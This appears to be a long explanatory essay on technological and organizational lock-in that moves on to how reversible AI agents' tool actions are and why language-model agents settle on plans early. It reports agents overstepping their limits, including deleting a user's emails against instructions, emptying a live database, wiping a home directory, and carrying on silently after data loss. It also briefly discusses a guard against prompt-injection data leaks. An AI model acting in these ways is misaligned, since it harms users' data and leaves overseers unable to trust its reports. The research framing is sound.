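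A small subsidy can't correct this. The next customer would get 20 from A and 8 from B, so a subsidy of 11 for choosing B has no effect. A subsidy of just over 12 attracts one customer, which makes B slightly better for the next. After about 40 subsidised customers, B needs no more subsidy and takes the whole market. Arthur describes governments that try to keep two such technologies in balance, such as road and rail, as being on a razor's edge.

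The model leaves out some ways of escaping lock-in. Customers can't delay their choice until they see which technology wins, and nobody owns a technology, so nobody can cut its price to win early customers. But customers who try to guess the winner may make lock-in more likely, because a technology that people expect to win attracts more customers.

### When nobody knows which technology is better

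In Arthur's model, every customer knows what each technology is worth at the time. In 1991, the economist Robin Cowan published a model in which people can learn the technologies' merits only by using them. He found that even a central planner who experiments in the best possible way can settle permanently on the worse technology.

A small example shows why. Suppose A gives 0.5 every step, and B gives either 1 or 0. A good B gives 1 on 80% of steps and a bad B on 20%, and the two are equally likely. If the planner can switch freely and has a discount factor of 0.95, its best policy is to try B and switch to A once B's failures outnumber its successes by two. If B is bad, the planner always switches eventually. But if B is good, there is still a one in 16 chance that it starts badly enough for the planner to drop it. The planner then uses A forever, because it learns nothing more about B while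 using A.

This planner can switch options without penalty. It could return to B at any time, but given what it has seen, it has no reason to. The only permanent mistake it can make is to reject B when B is better, because it keeps testing B for as long as it uses it.

Any learner that repeats what has worked will be biased against options that at first look worse than they are, particularly risky and unfamiliar ones. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. Slower, less precise or more forgetful learning reduces the bias, but it also makes the learner more likely to persist with options that really are bad.

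The bias remains even if the learner tries a disappointing option less often instead of abandoning it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which an option's true average is zero and its results have a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. Across many learners, the mean final average is −0.141, and 58.7% end up with a negative average. Ten more tries bring an initial average of +1 down to an expected 0.17, while one more try brings an initial average of −1 up only to an expected −0.67.

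Denrell also considers learners who update their beliefs correctly by Bayes' rule, and finds that this doesn't remove the problem completely. Their beliefs are right on average, but if results and prior beliefs are normally distributed, more than half end up with a belief below the prior average, balanced by a minority with high estimates.

### How skill becomes an exit cost

Organizations also get better at whatever they do most. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploitation, using and refining what an organization already knows, from exploration, searching for something new. Exploitation brings quicker and more certain rewards, so an organization that learns from its results does more of it. With practice the organization becomes more skilled, which raises the rewards again. March concludes that an organization can become so good at an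 inferior activity that it does not take up better ones.

Getting better at an old process can make it less worthwhile to switch to a better one. Barbara Levitt and James March named this the competency trap in 1988, and Daniel Levinthal and March described related traps in 1993. Suppose a steel company earns 0.5 per step with its old process. A new process would earn 0.3 at first and improve by 0.05 per step until it reached 0.7. With a discount factor of 0.95, switching now gains about 2.4 units of discounted reward. If the company first improves the old process until it earns 0.65, switching loses about 0.6 units, even though the new process would still earn more once the workers had mastered it.

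A company that tries the new process for only three or four steps will reject it too early, because the new process will still be no better than the old one by then. A company that looks further ahead but decides too late will be right to keep the old process. Its mistake was to invest so much in the old process without considering the new one.

*The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing* (1994) models the same conflict for a single agent. Practice with any one technology improves its results only up to a limit, so the agent must keep switching technologies to sustain long-run growth. But each switch destroys part of the skill the agent has built up.

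An organization can also lose its ability to notice that it should change. In a simulation by March, 50 members hold beliefs about 30 yes-or-no questions, and the organization has an official set of beliefs. Members gradually adopt the official beliefs, while the organization learns from members who are right more often than it is. Eventually everyone agrees, whether or not they are right, and nobody changes their mind again. Across 80 runs of each setting, the organization's final beliefs were most accurate when it learned quickly from its members and they learned slowly from it. When members conform quickly, they adopt its errors before it can learn from their disagreement.

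He then gave the right answer to each question a 2% chance of changing each period. Without new members, the official beliefs became more accurate at first but eventually did no better than chance. When each member had a 10% chance per period of being replaced, the beliefs stayed moderately accurate. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they were sometimes right where they disagreed with the official view.

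### Three phases of organizational lock-in

Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, combine these ideas in a theory of how organizations become locked in:

1. **Preformation.** The organization has many options, though its history and culture already favour some of them. One decision happens to start a process that reinforces itself.
2. **Formation.** Each repetition makes the same choice more attractive. The organization can still change course, but with increasing difficulty.
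3. **Lock-in.** One way of working dominates, and even newcomers have to adopt it.

They describe four processes that can drive the second phase. Shared rules become more useful as more people follow them, practices come to depend on each other, people get better at what they already do, and people choose what they expect others to choose. All four might occur in a steel company that organised its shifts, suppliers and training around one furnace.

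The third phase, lock-in, is rarely absolute, because managers can order a change and employees can vary how they carry out a routine. Sydow and colleagues therefore compare it to a corridor, in which people have some room to move but cannot turn onto another path.

They also distinguish path dependence from two better-known problems. Past spending, like a write-down, isn't a cost of leaving, so it doesn't by itself lock a company in. In escalating commitment, people keep putting money into a failing project to avoid admitting a mistake. Path dependence usually begins with a long period of success, so a company that watches only for losses may notice it too late. In *Complexity, Decision-Making and Cognitive Path Dependency*, Koch, Eisend and Petermann suggest that complex decisions increase the danger of path dependence, because people simplify such decisions with rules of thumb and can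 then miss a change in circumstances.

The theory is difficult to test, since almost any fixed practice could become inefficient one day. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch say in a later article, *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence* (2020), that path dependence is the exception and that researchers have mostly studied it through historical cases. Cases like the failure of Polaroid and Kodak to master digital photography show how lock-in can happen, but not how often companies in the same position escape, because researchers tend to choose companies that didn't escape.

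### Laboratory tests

In a laboratory, experimenters can decide which option is worse and how large a head start it gets. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan did this with two competing platforms, each of which became more valuable as more people used it. They believed theirs was the first such experiment, according to their summary quoted in Klein (2009), *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*. According to HKUST (2010), Hossain's university, the market always moved to the better platform.

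Heggedal and Helland (2012) repeated the experiment and got almost the same result, even when the worse platform began with a monopoly. They then raised some of the payoffs for non-equilibrium outcomes, in which at least one player would have done better by choosing differently. After this change, players no longer moved reliably to the better platform. By the usual theoretical criteria, the change should not have mattered, because it didn't affect which platform was better or which was safer.

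Together, the two experiments suggest that a group can escape an inferior standard, but that its success depends on details of the incentives. They test whether people can coordinate a move, so they provide less evidence about a company that would also have to give up years of accumulated skill and equipment.

Early success can also make people slower to leave even when they have little to lose by switching. In *Confidence Freeze* (2026), participants switched on 32% of trials when they hadn't just lost, 35% after one loss and 51% after two losses in a row, with little further increase after that. Among participants who had a high rate of success, the probability of switching rose noticeably less as losses accumulated. If the same is true of managers, a successful start raises the exit cost and makes them less responsive to evidence that they should leave.

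### The dispute about the QWERTY keyboard

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that it became the standard through early accidents and then stayed because typists, employers and typing schools depended on each other's choices. Typists learned the layout that employers had, and employers bought the machines that typists could use. August Dvorak and William Dealey designed an alternative in the 1930s that never caught on, although Arthur mentions reports that it was 35% faster.

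Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that there was no good evidence for such a large advantage. They criticised the design of a favourable 1944 US Navy test, in which Dvorak may have been involved. They also pointed to a 1956 test for the US government that found no benefit from retraining typists. If Dvorak's layout is hardly better, the survival of QWERTY doesn't show that markets get stuck with bad standards.

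More recently, Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that the inventors chose QWERTY because it was a good solution to a mechanical problem. In the first typewriters, neighbouring metal arms tended to jam when a typist used them one after the other, so QWERTY put letters that rarely occur together in English on neighbouring arms. In the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, pairs of letters that could jam occur 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout.

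They also examined about 600 letters and other documents from the inventors' circle. These contain little about the keyboard, so they don't show conclusively why it took the form it did. But in an 1872 letter, the inventor's partner James Densmore wrote that the change of layout made little difference and that it was better for all the machines to be alike.

This evidence weakens the claim that QWERTY was an accident, but the layout could still be locked in. Preventing jams was an advantage in 1873 but is not one on a computer, and a good early choice that persists after its purpose is gone is what Sydow and colleagues mean by path dependence. Arthur also wrote that most real cases begin with a technology that suited the conditions of its time.

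Whether typists are locked in depends on how much faster they would become. Suppose someone types for an hour a day and would need 100 hours of practice to switch. If the new layout is 35% faster, they recover those hours in just over a year. If it is 5% faster, recovering them takes almost six years, and many people would reasonably choose not to switch. Computer users can now change their layout almost for free, yet few do. This suggests that the benefit is small compared with the effort of retraining, which makes QWERTY a weak example of a serious mistake.

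### Entering with the exit in mind

An agent that expects its exit cost to rise should plan how it will leave before it enters. The most useful precaution is an early review. Suppose again that the exit cost rises by 0.05 a step, and that the agent can't judge B from its rewards but can arrange one review. A review after one step that is right 80% of the time gives a score of 0.602, compared with 0.591 for a perfect review after four steps. The early review scores higher despite being less accurate because the exit cost is still low when the agent gets the result. After a bad result from the 80% review, leaving is worthwhile only if the exit cost is below 0.16, which means within the first three steps.

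The agent should also decide in advance which results would make it leave, because *Confidence Freeze* suggests that success may later weaken its response to losses. March's simulation is a reason for an organization to include newcomers in the review.

A trial period keeps the exit cost at zero for a limited time. If the agent needs four steps to recognise a bad B, a trial of that length raises its score from 0.591 to 0.672. This gain equals a one-time reward of about 1.6 units at the start, which is more than A yields in three steps. A shorter trial is worth much less, because it ends before the agent knows whether to leave. A company negotiating such a trial should first work out how long it will take to tell a bad process from a slow start.

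Often the exit cost rises because the alternative decays. The old furnaces rust, and the people who could run them find other jobs. If maintenance would keep the exit cost at zero during the same four steps, the agent should be willing to give up as much as about 0.44 in reward per step for it, nearly as much as A's whole reward. Once the agent knows that B is good, it should stop maintaining the alternative, unless B might later turn bad.

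## Which actions of an AI agent can be undone

An agent can keep an exit open only if it knows which of its actions might close that exit. In the hub, it can identify those actions from a map by finding the end components. A deployed AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a payment service, rarely has such a map.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines 177,436 tools published for agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that change something, rather than just reading or analysing it, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a computer. Nobody can list every state the web could be in, and other people keep changing it while the agent works.

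Deciding whether an action can be undone would be hard even with a complete description. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, note that it is NP-complete to decide whether some reasonably short sequence of steps undoes a given action from every state. Developers therefore tend to label single actions in advance by whether the agent could undo them.

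### What the agent believes and what it has changed

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into its beliefs, which are held in its context (the text the model works from), and the changes it has made in the world. An operator can always roll back the beliefs by cutting the context at an earlier point, but can roll back the world only if the agent's actions allow it. For example, an agent in the hub that forgot its last three signals would return to its earlier belief about region B, but an agent that had gone through the door would still be in B even if it forgot doing so.

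Cutting an agent's context can also do harm. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalogue of incidents, describes an assistant whose user had told it to suggest deletions but not make them. The assistant condensed its context, lost that instruction and deleted more than 200 emails. An agent that forgets making a payment might pay twice, so the operator needs a record of its actions that remains after the context is cut.

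### Four classes and a ratio

Zhai and colleagues put every action into one of four classes. The examples come from their event-planning task.

| Class | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action doesn't change the world | Searching for a venue |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Drafting a budget |
| Compensable | Nothing undoes it exactly, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Booking a venue |
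| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or it would cost too much | Paying the final bill |

They then define the reversibility ratio of a task as

ρ = (number of idempotent and reversible tools) / (number of tools available).

The event-planning task has 15 steps: eight searches and drafts, five compensable steps such as sending invitations, and two payments. If each step uses its own tool, the ratio of search and draft tools to all tools is 8/15, or about 0.53. If a person makes the payments instead and the agent loses those two tools, the ratio rises to 8/13, or about 0.62.

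A developer can calculate the ratio before the agent starts, but it doesn't reflect how the agent will use its tools. Zhai and colleagues infer that in a run of n actions, at least (1 − ρ)n on average will be hard or impossible to undo. That is true only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. If the event planner makes 100 searches and then one booking, the formula gives 47 such actions, although only the booking is hard to undo. The ratio also leaves out the order of the steps, which matters because the user can easily change the plan while the agent is still searching and drafting.

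To test the theory, they had a simulated user change the request partway through a task, for example from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue just after the agent had sent a proposal for the dinner. Their method finds the earliest conflicting action that the agent can't undo exactly, compensates for it, and plans again from there. Over 144 runs, it scored 3.07 out of 5 and threw away 0.8 finished steps per run. Starting from scratch scored about the same, 3.17, but threw away 11.4 steps per run.

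| Reversibility ratio | Agent knew the change in advance | Agent rolled back to the conflict | Agent carried on without undoing anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.89 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| 0.75 | 3.83 | 3.06 | 2.78 |
| 0.50 | 3.52 | 2.84 | 2.96 |
| 0.25 | 3.36 | 2.92 | 2.92 |

The gap between the first two columns of scores measures what the agent lost by learning of the change late. It is 0.19 when every tool is idempotent or reversible and 0.77 at a ratio of 0.75, then shrinks to 0.68 and 0.44. In this test, whether the agent had any tools it couldn't exactly undo mattered more than how many it had. The tools were simulated and a language model gave the scores, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

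### Five classes and a recovery contract

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a finer scale that also tells the agent when to ask for permission.

| Class | Recovery | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | None needed | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
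| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | None, as when the agent discloses a secret or destroys the only copy of a file | Never act without authorisation |

An action belongs in R1 only if the earlier state is fully recorded, the agent already has the authority to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

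A developer can move some actions to a lower class by declaring a recovery contract, which specifies what the system will copy, how it will restore the copy and how long it will keep it. The system must confirm that the copy exists before the agent acts. If it can't, the original class applies. For example, overwriting a private file might be R4 without a copy and R1 with one. No contract can lower the class of a disclosure, because people who have read the information will still know it after the system restores a backup.

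Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools. They put 333 in R0, the class for tools that change nothing, and 115 in R4, more than half of the remaining 203. One of them then reviewed a sample of 148 tools with AI assistance and agreed with the draft on 75, usually choosing a higher class when they differed. The reviewer agreed on only one of the 31 tools in R1. Many of the disagreements were about whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it, which depend on where the tool is running and can't be determined from the tool's name alone.

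MCP already lets developers annotate a tool as read-only, destructive, or "open-world" (interacting with outside systems). Waghmare and Sufi translated these annotations into their classes for 481 tools and found that 118, or about 25%, differed from the draft classes. The annotations gave a higher class for 85 tools and a lower one for 33. The annotations can't express compensation, so all 13 R2 tools were classed differently. For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the agent has to ask for approval. With the annotations alone, it would act freely with 20 tools that need approval under the draft classes, and ask about 41 that don't. Since the reviewer disagreed with so much of the draft, these figures can't show which set of labels is better.

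### Where simple undo fails

The recovery experiments are more informative, because Waghmare and Sufi carried out each action, tried to undo it and compared the result with the starting state.

| Action | Undo | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | Restore the saved copy | Worked in 4 of 4 cases with no later edits, but erased a later edit by someone else in 8 of 8 |
| Save a change in Git, a version-control system | Reset to the previous version | Worked for ordinary changes, but lost the record of an unfinished merge in 2 of 2 cases |
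| Create a database table | Delete the table | Worked for a plain table, but erased a row added later in 2 of 2 cases |
| Update a database | Roll back the update | Failed in 2 of 2 cases, because the update was already permanent |
| Close a browser tab with unsaved text | Reopen the tab | A plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and a formatted-text editor came back empty in all three |

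The database table is the most worrying case. When the agent deletes the table, the database returns exactly to its starting state, so an automatic check would report success even though someone's later work is gone. A good check has to look for that work as well as for the agent's mistake. For files, merging the two sets of changes removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's when the edits were in different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge method left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

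Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe particular weaknesses, so the results don't measure how often undo fails in practice. But they show that the same undo command can be safe at one moment and destructive at another. Trying to undo an error can also do more damage than the error itself. Tom's Hardware reports in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* that an agent trying to reverse an error mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

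### How often agents take irreversible actions

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) has the best usage figures. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If such calls were spread randomly, a task of 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of including at least one. But they probably cluster in certain kinds of task, so many long tasks will have none and others will have several.

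A language model made these classifications from one company's traffic in late 2025 and early 2026, when nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Anthropic also couldn't link the calls into sessions, so the figure doesn't cover actions that are harmless on their own but irreversible when combined.

The same research found that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting is a sensible way to supervise reversible work, but it cannot undo an irreversible action the agent has already taken.

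Accident reports are less encouraging. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents misusing files. Where the outcome was known, 23% involved total data loss and another 17% partial loss. People are more likely to report a disaster than a near miss, so these are not accident rates. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened, which gives temporary copies more time to expire.

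A routine action can become irreversible, as happened in a case from July 2026. SecurityLab's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026), a Russian news report based on the developer's own account, describes how Claude Opus 5, working on a website with direct access to its live database, ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a scratch database, which it empties before use. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead, so the command emptied that one.

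The command reset all 22 tables, which held the site's users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because the command rebuilt the database from old instructions that didn't include them. The developer recovered most but not all of the data from backups and other sources. The same command would have been harmless on a real scratch database, so any fixed label for it would have been wrong in one of the two cases. A rule that also checked the address could have caught the mistake.

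### Why labels on single actions are not enough

Suppose a file has one backup. The agent can undo deleting the file by restoring the backup, and it can undo deleting the backup by copying the file again. Each action is restorable on its own, but if the agent takes both, the contents are gone.

A series of actions labelled reversible can close off a region only if the labels leave something out, as they usually do in practice. If each label is correct for the state the agent is in, the agent can exactly undo each action from the state that action leads to, so it can undo the whole series by working backwards. The second deletion breaks this condition because no other copy exists by then.

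Labeling actions as reversible or irreversible leaves out how long they stay reversible. Suppose an agent makes ten bookings 25 minutes apart and can cancel each one for an hour after making it. By the time it makes the last booking, it can no longer cancel the first seven, even though each was correctly labeled reversible when the agent made it.

The cost of undoing an action can also change over time. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that places an order and then tries to get the item back into its cart. If the order hasn't shipped, the agent cancels it, finds the item again and adds it to the cart, at a cost of 1 each. After shipping, it has to return the item at a cost of 10 instead of cancelling, which raises the total from 3 to 12. Both totals assume that all goes well. The item may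 become unavailable each time the agent tries to add it, so the worst-case cost has no limit, as with the climb out of B.

Small penalties for undoing actions can add up. If each penalty is at most 3, undoing twenty actions may bring a total penalty of 60, even though every action passed the test.

Whether an action can be undone can also depend on what the agent has already read. Reading a private file and opening a web page each change nothing, but an agent that puts the file's contents into the page's address has disclosed them. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that, once the agent has read something, assigns R4 to any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs, including 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. The guard would have stopped to ask before the harmful action in all 29, compared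 with 18 for a rule that asks only before actions that change something. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, the guard would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the rule. The guard caught the 11 additional attacks only because it treated web pages as a way for data to leak, but the results show that remembering earlier actions can help a lot with few extra interruptions.

A program can also use the current state to check, just before each action, whether it can be undone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this with a hand-written list of which actions undo which. It scores a sequence of undo steps by its weakest step and blocks the action if the score is below 0.8. In tests with six models in three customer-service settings, it improved the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations. It helped weaker models with airline bookings, but one stronger model's score on retail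 tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The scores measure only completed tasks, so the program may have prevented some damage that they don't reflect. Still, customers often want something final, such as a refund or an order, and an agent that avoids every irreversible step can't provide it.

A better test is whether an action rules out any outcome that the user might still want. Applying it takes a map of the possible states and the actions that lead from one to another, but the map can be small. The map for a file and its backup has four states, one for each combination of copies that still exist. The state with no copies is a bottom component, which means the agent cannot leave it. An agent that checked this map would delete either copy but never both. A developer could draw similar maps for an order or a booking, with the cancellation deadline as part of the state.

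Outside such maps, the agent has to rely on labels and ask a person when the labels are inconclusive, much as the learning agents described earlier ask a mentor. It may have to ask often. Under Waghmare and Sufi's guard, only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a request for approval.

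## How language-model agents settle on a plan

An agent built on a language model can commit itself just by settling on one reading of its task, even if it takes no irreversible action. The agent works in a loop in which the model writes down its next step, calls a tool and gets the result back as text. All of this stays in the model's context, so an assumption from step 2 is still part of its input at step 20, where it affects what the agent searches for and which results it gives weight to.

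*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored, then download the code and start a server. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Alex in the staff directory, then sent the question to someone else and waited. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply, although it could have gone back to the directory at any time.

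Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, call a commitment premature when settling early keeps an agent from making a useful revision. A premature interpretation, unlike an irreversible choice, leaves all the alternatives available, so the agent is stuck only until it reconsiders.

### Early errors and unused evidence

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs of agents that work in a computer terminal. The runs covered 89 tasks, three agent programs and seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now more than a year old. A language model drafted the labels, and two people checked every run. In half of the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. By about step 12, half of the runs had passed the point after which the agent never recovered, though recovery may still have been possible. The first outward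 sign of trouble had appeared in half of the runs by about step 16.

This delay is dangerous if the agent can do things it can't undo. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of calls were irreversible. If such calls were spread evenly, an agent that took nine steps between an error and the first sign of it would have about a 7% chance of making at least one irreversible call in those steps.

The agents often had the information they needed to catch their errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Some failures had another cause. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software then issued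 a final answer that no agent had written.

These figures come from failed runs, so they can't show that settling early causes failure. Successful agents may settle just as early, on an interpretation that happens to be right.

*DERELAB* (2026) tests more directly whether models revise a conclusion when given evidence that weakens it. GPT-5-mini recognised that the evidence did so in 95.4% of cases, but gave the correct revised answer in only 20.3%. The bias nearly disappeared in another model, Qwen3-32B, when it reasoned at length before answering. Recognising contrary evidence is therefore a separate ability from acting on it.

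According to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), models also do worse in conversation when they attempt an answer before the user has supplied all the details, and then rely too heavily on their earlier wrong attempts. A reply, *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), objects that an early guess isn't necessarily a mistake. The simulated users in the test didn't correct wrong assumptions, but many real users would. If a correction is likely to follow, guessing early can be an efficient way to find out what someone wants.

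### Stable behaviour can be wrong

If an agent settles on a plan early in a task, repeated runs of that task should look alike. Mehta and Datta tested this with Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model. The agent answered each of 100 questions ten times, searching for documents each time. At several steps, they recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents its input inside the network, and measured how similar it was across the ten runs.

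The number of steps the agent took varied less on questions with more similar hidden states at step 4. The correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the differences between questions. For two other 2024 models, Qwen-2.5-72B and Phi-3, the correlations were −0.65 and −0.36.

Runs that find the same documents tend to behave similarly, which explains much of the link between the agent's hidden states and stable behaviour. The similarity of the text the agent had read predicted stable behaviour better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta controlled for that text, the hidden states added almost nothing to the prediction. The link was also absent on the harder half of the questions.

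Similarity also did not separate right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.903 for questions the agent usually got right and 0.932 for the 21 questions it usually got wrong in the same way, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On each of those 21 questions, the agent was right at most twice in ten runs but gave the same wrong answer at least six times, so an operator who checked an answer by running the agent again would probably have seen the same error.

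Mehta and Datta then gave the agent an instruction at step 3 to commit to a strategy, and compared this with neutral filler text of the same length.

| Text added at step 3 | Relative variation in number of steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral filler | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The instruction reduced variation by 28% compared with the filler, but by only 15% compared with no added text, and the 15% reduction is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy didn't improve in either comparison. The measurements may be more useful for monitoring. After seeing three partial runs of a question, a simple classifier could tell a stable question from a variable one about 81% of the time. An operator could gather more evidence on the variable questions, but would still need another way to check the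 stable ones.

A model can also settle too early within a single answer. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, cut off a model's written reasoning at regular points and asked for an immediate answer each time. If the early answers match the final one, the rest of the reasoning made no difference to it. On a test of common sense, reasoning that settled early contained 0.47 logical flaws on average, compared with 0.17 when confidence grew gradually. On three harder tests, reasoning that settled early contained only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many flaws as reasoning in which confidence grew gradually.

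Gai and colleagues also trained models to become confident more gradually. On difficult arithmetic puzzles, this raised accuracy by 42 percentage points over ordinary reinforcement learning. Ordinary training made little progress on these puzzles because the models rarely reasoned this way on hard problems, so there was little gradual reasoning to reward. The trained models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, but the result indicates that early settling is partly a habit that training can change.

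### How far ahead to look

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, trace early errors to agents that judge each action by how good it looks immediately. Suppose the left path scores 1 now and leads to a dead end, while the right path scores 0 now and 10 on the next step. An agent that compares only immediate scores goes left, while one that looks one step further goes right. Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that the loss from choosing by immediate scores can be arbitrarily large. They also prove that beam search, which keeps several candidate paths, has the same weakness however many it keeps, since enough attractive dead ends will push the right path off the list.

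The experiments used agents that answer questions by following links in a database of facts. The agents knew all the links, so uncertainty about the environment could not explain their mistakes. The proposed remedy, FLARE, simulates several steps ahead, has a language model score the resulting paths, and uses the scores to choose the first action. The agent takes only that action and then plans again.

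| How the agent chooses | Fell for a planted trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the next score only | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

All the methods did about equally well when the experimenters forced a correct first action, and all of them failed when the forced first action was the trap. The first choice therefore mattered more than anything the agent did later.

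The models were versions of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o from 2024, and the diagnosis may fit newer ones less well. A model that reasons at length before acting can compare consequences as it reasons. On a set of household tasks, an agent trained to do this with reinforcement learning succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for an agent using FLARE and 61.3% for the basic step-by-step agent. Lookahead also requires a way to predict where an action leads. FLARE usually looks at most three steps ahead, so an agent using it would miss a good region that lies 20 unrewarded steps away.

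*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that have to plan without a map. In one task, the agent must fetch a coin from a known room in a nine-room building, but it doesn't know how the rooms connect. A cautious agent plans only as far as it has seen, while an aggressive agent guesses the rest of the map, plans the whole route, and replans when a move fails. Some aggressive agents also received accurate statistical hints, such as that room 2 is east of room 1 in 86% of the buildings.

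The table gives averages over 100 buildings and three models, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, for agents that wrote their own plans.

| Agent | Solved | Failed attempts | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100% | 0.04 | 4.37 |
| Aggressive, no hints | 99% | 2.80 | 3.80 |
| Aggressive, with hints | 100% | 1.54 | 2.54 |

With hints, aggressive planning took about 40% fewer model calls. It does better overall if a failed attempt is less bad than about 1.2 extra model calls, a threshold that falls to about 0.2 without hints.

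A failed move did little harm in this task because it left the agent in the same room. If the first failure had ended the run, the cautious agent would still have solved at least about 96% of the problems, and the aggressive one far fewer. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend caution where failures are expensive or irreversible, such as in a laboratory procedure, though they didn't test such a setting.

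The agents also relied too heavily on the hints. Some agents wrote a formal description of the building for a separate planning program, and they often entered likely connections as facts. A route that relies on three independent connections, each 86% likely to exist, is valid only 64% of the time. With hints, Gemini-3-Flash also made more plans that contradicted information it already had, which caused 0.79 failures per problem, compared with 0.47 without hints. It sometimes restored a likely connection after observing that it was missing. The hints were always statistically correct, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm wrong hints would do.

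Huang and colleagues also tried an agent that starts aggressively and becomes cautious after several failures. When it wrote its own plans, it needed almost as few calls as the aggressive agent and failed less often. This policy is sensible in a building where the agent can try again, but it puts the risky moves first, which is the wrong order if one of them might be irreversible.

### Whether one more test is worth its cost

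An agent can often check an assumption before relying on it. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies when it should do so, using a variant of Pandora's box, the search problem described earlier. One of three boxes contains a prize. Each check multiplies the agent's eventual reward by γ, and naming a box ends the task. The paper's rule is to name a box once the probability that it contains the prize exceeds γ, and otherwise to check the most likely box.

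This rule is right for two boxes, because a single check reveals where the prize is and is therefore worth γ. It is slightly too cautious for three boxes. If the probabilities are 65%, 20% and 15% and γ is 0.7, naming the first box at once scores 0.65 on average, while checking that box first scores about 0.63.

Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, followed the rule in 23 of 100 problems without the probabilities and in 94 with them. Its average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625, compared with 0.649 for the rule. Part of this gain reflects the extra information. But with the probabilities and no room to reason, the model followed the rule in only 20 problems, so it needed both.

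Real tasks rarely state the probabilities, so the method has to estimate them. In one test, the agent could answer a factual question from memory or look it up first, which multiplied its reward by γ. It should look the answer up if

γ × (chance of being right after looking it up) ≥ chance of being right from memory.

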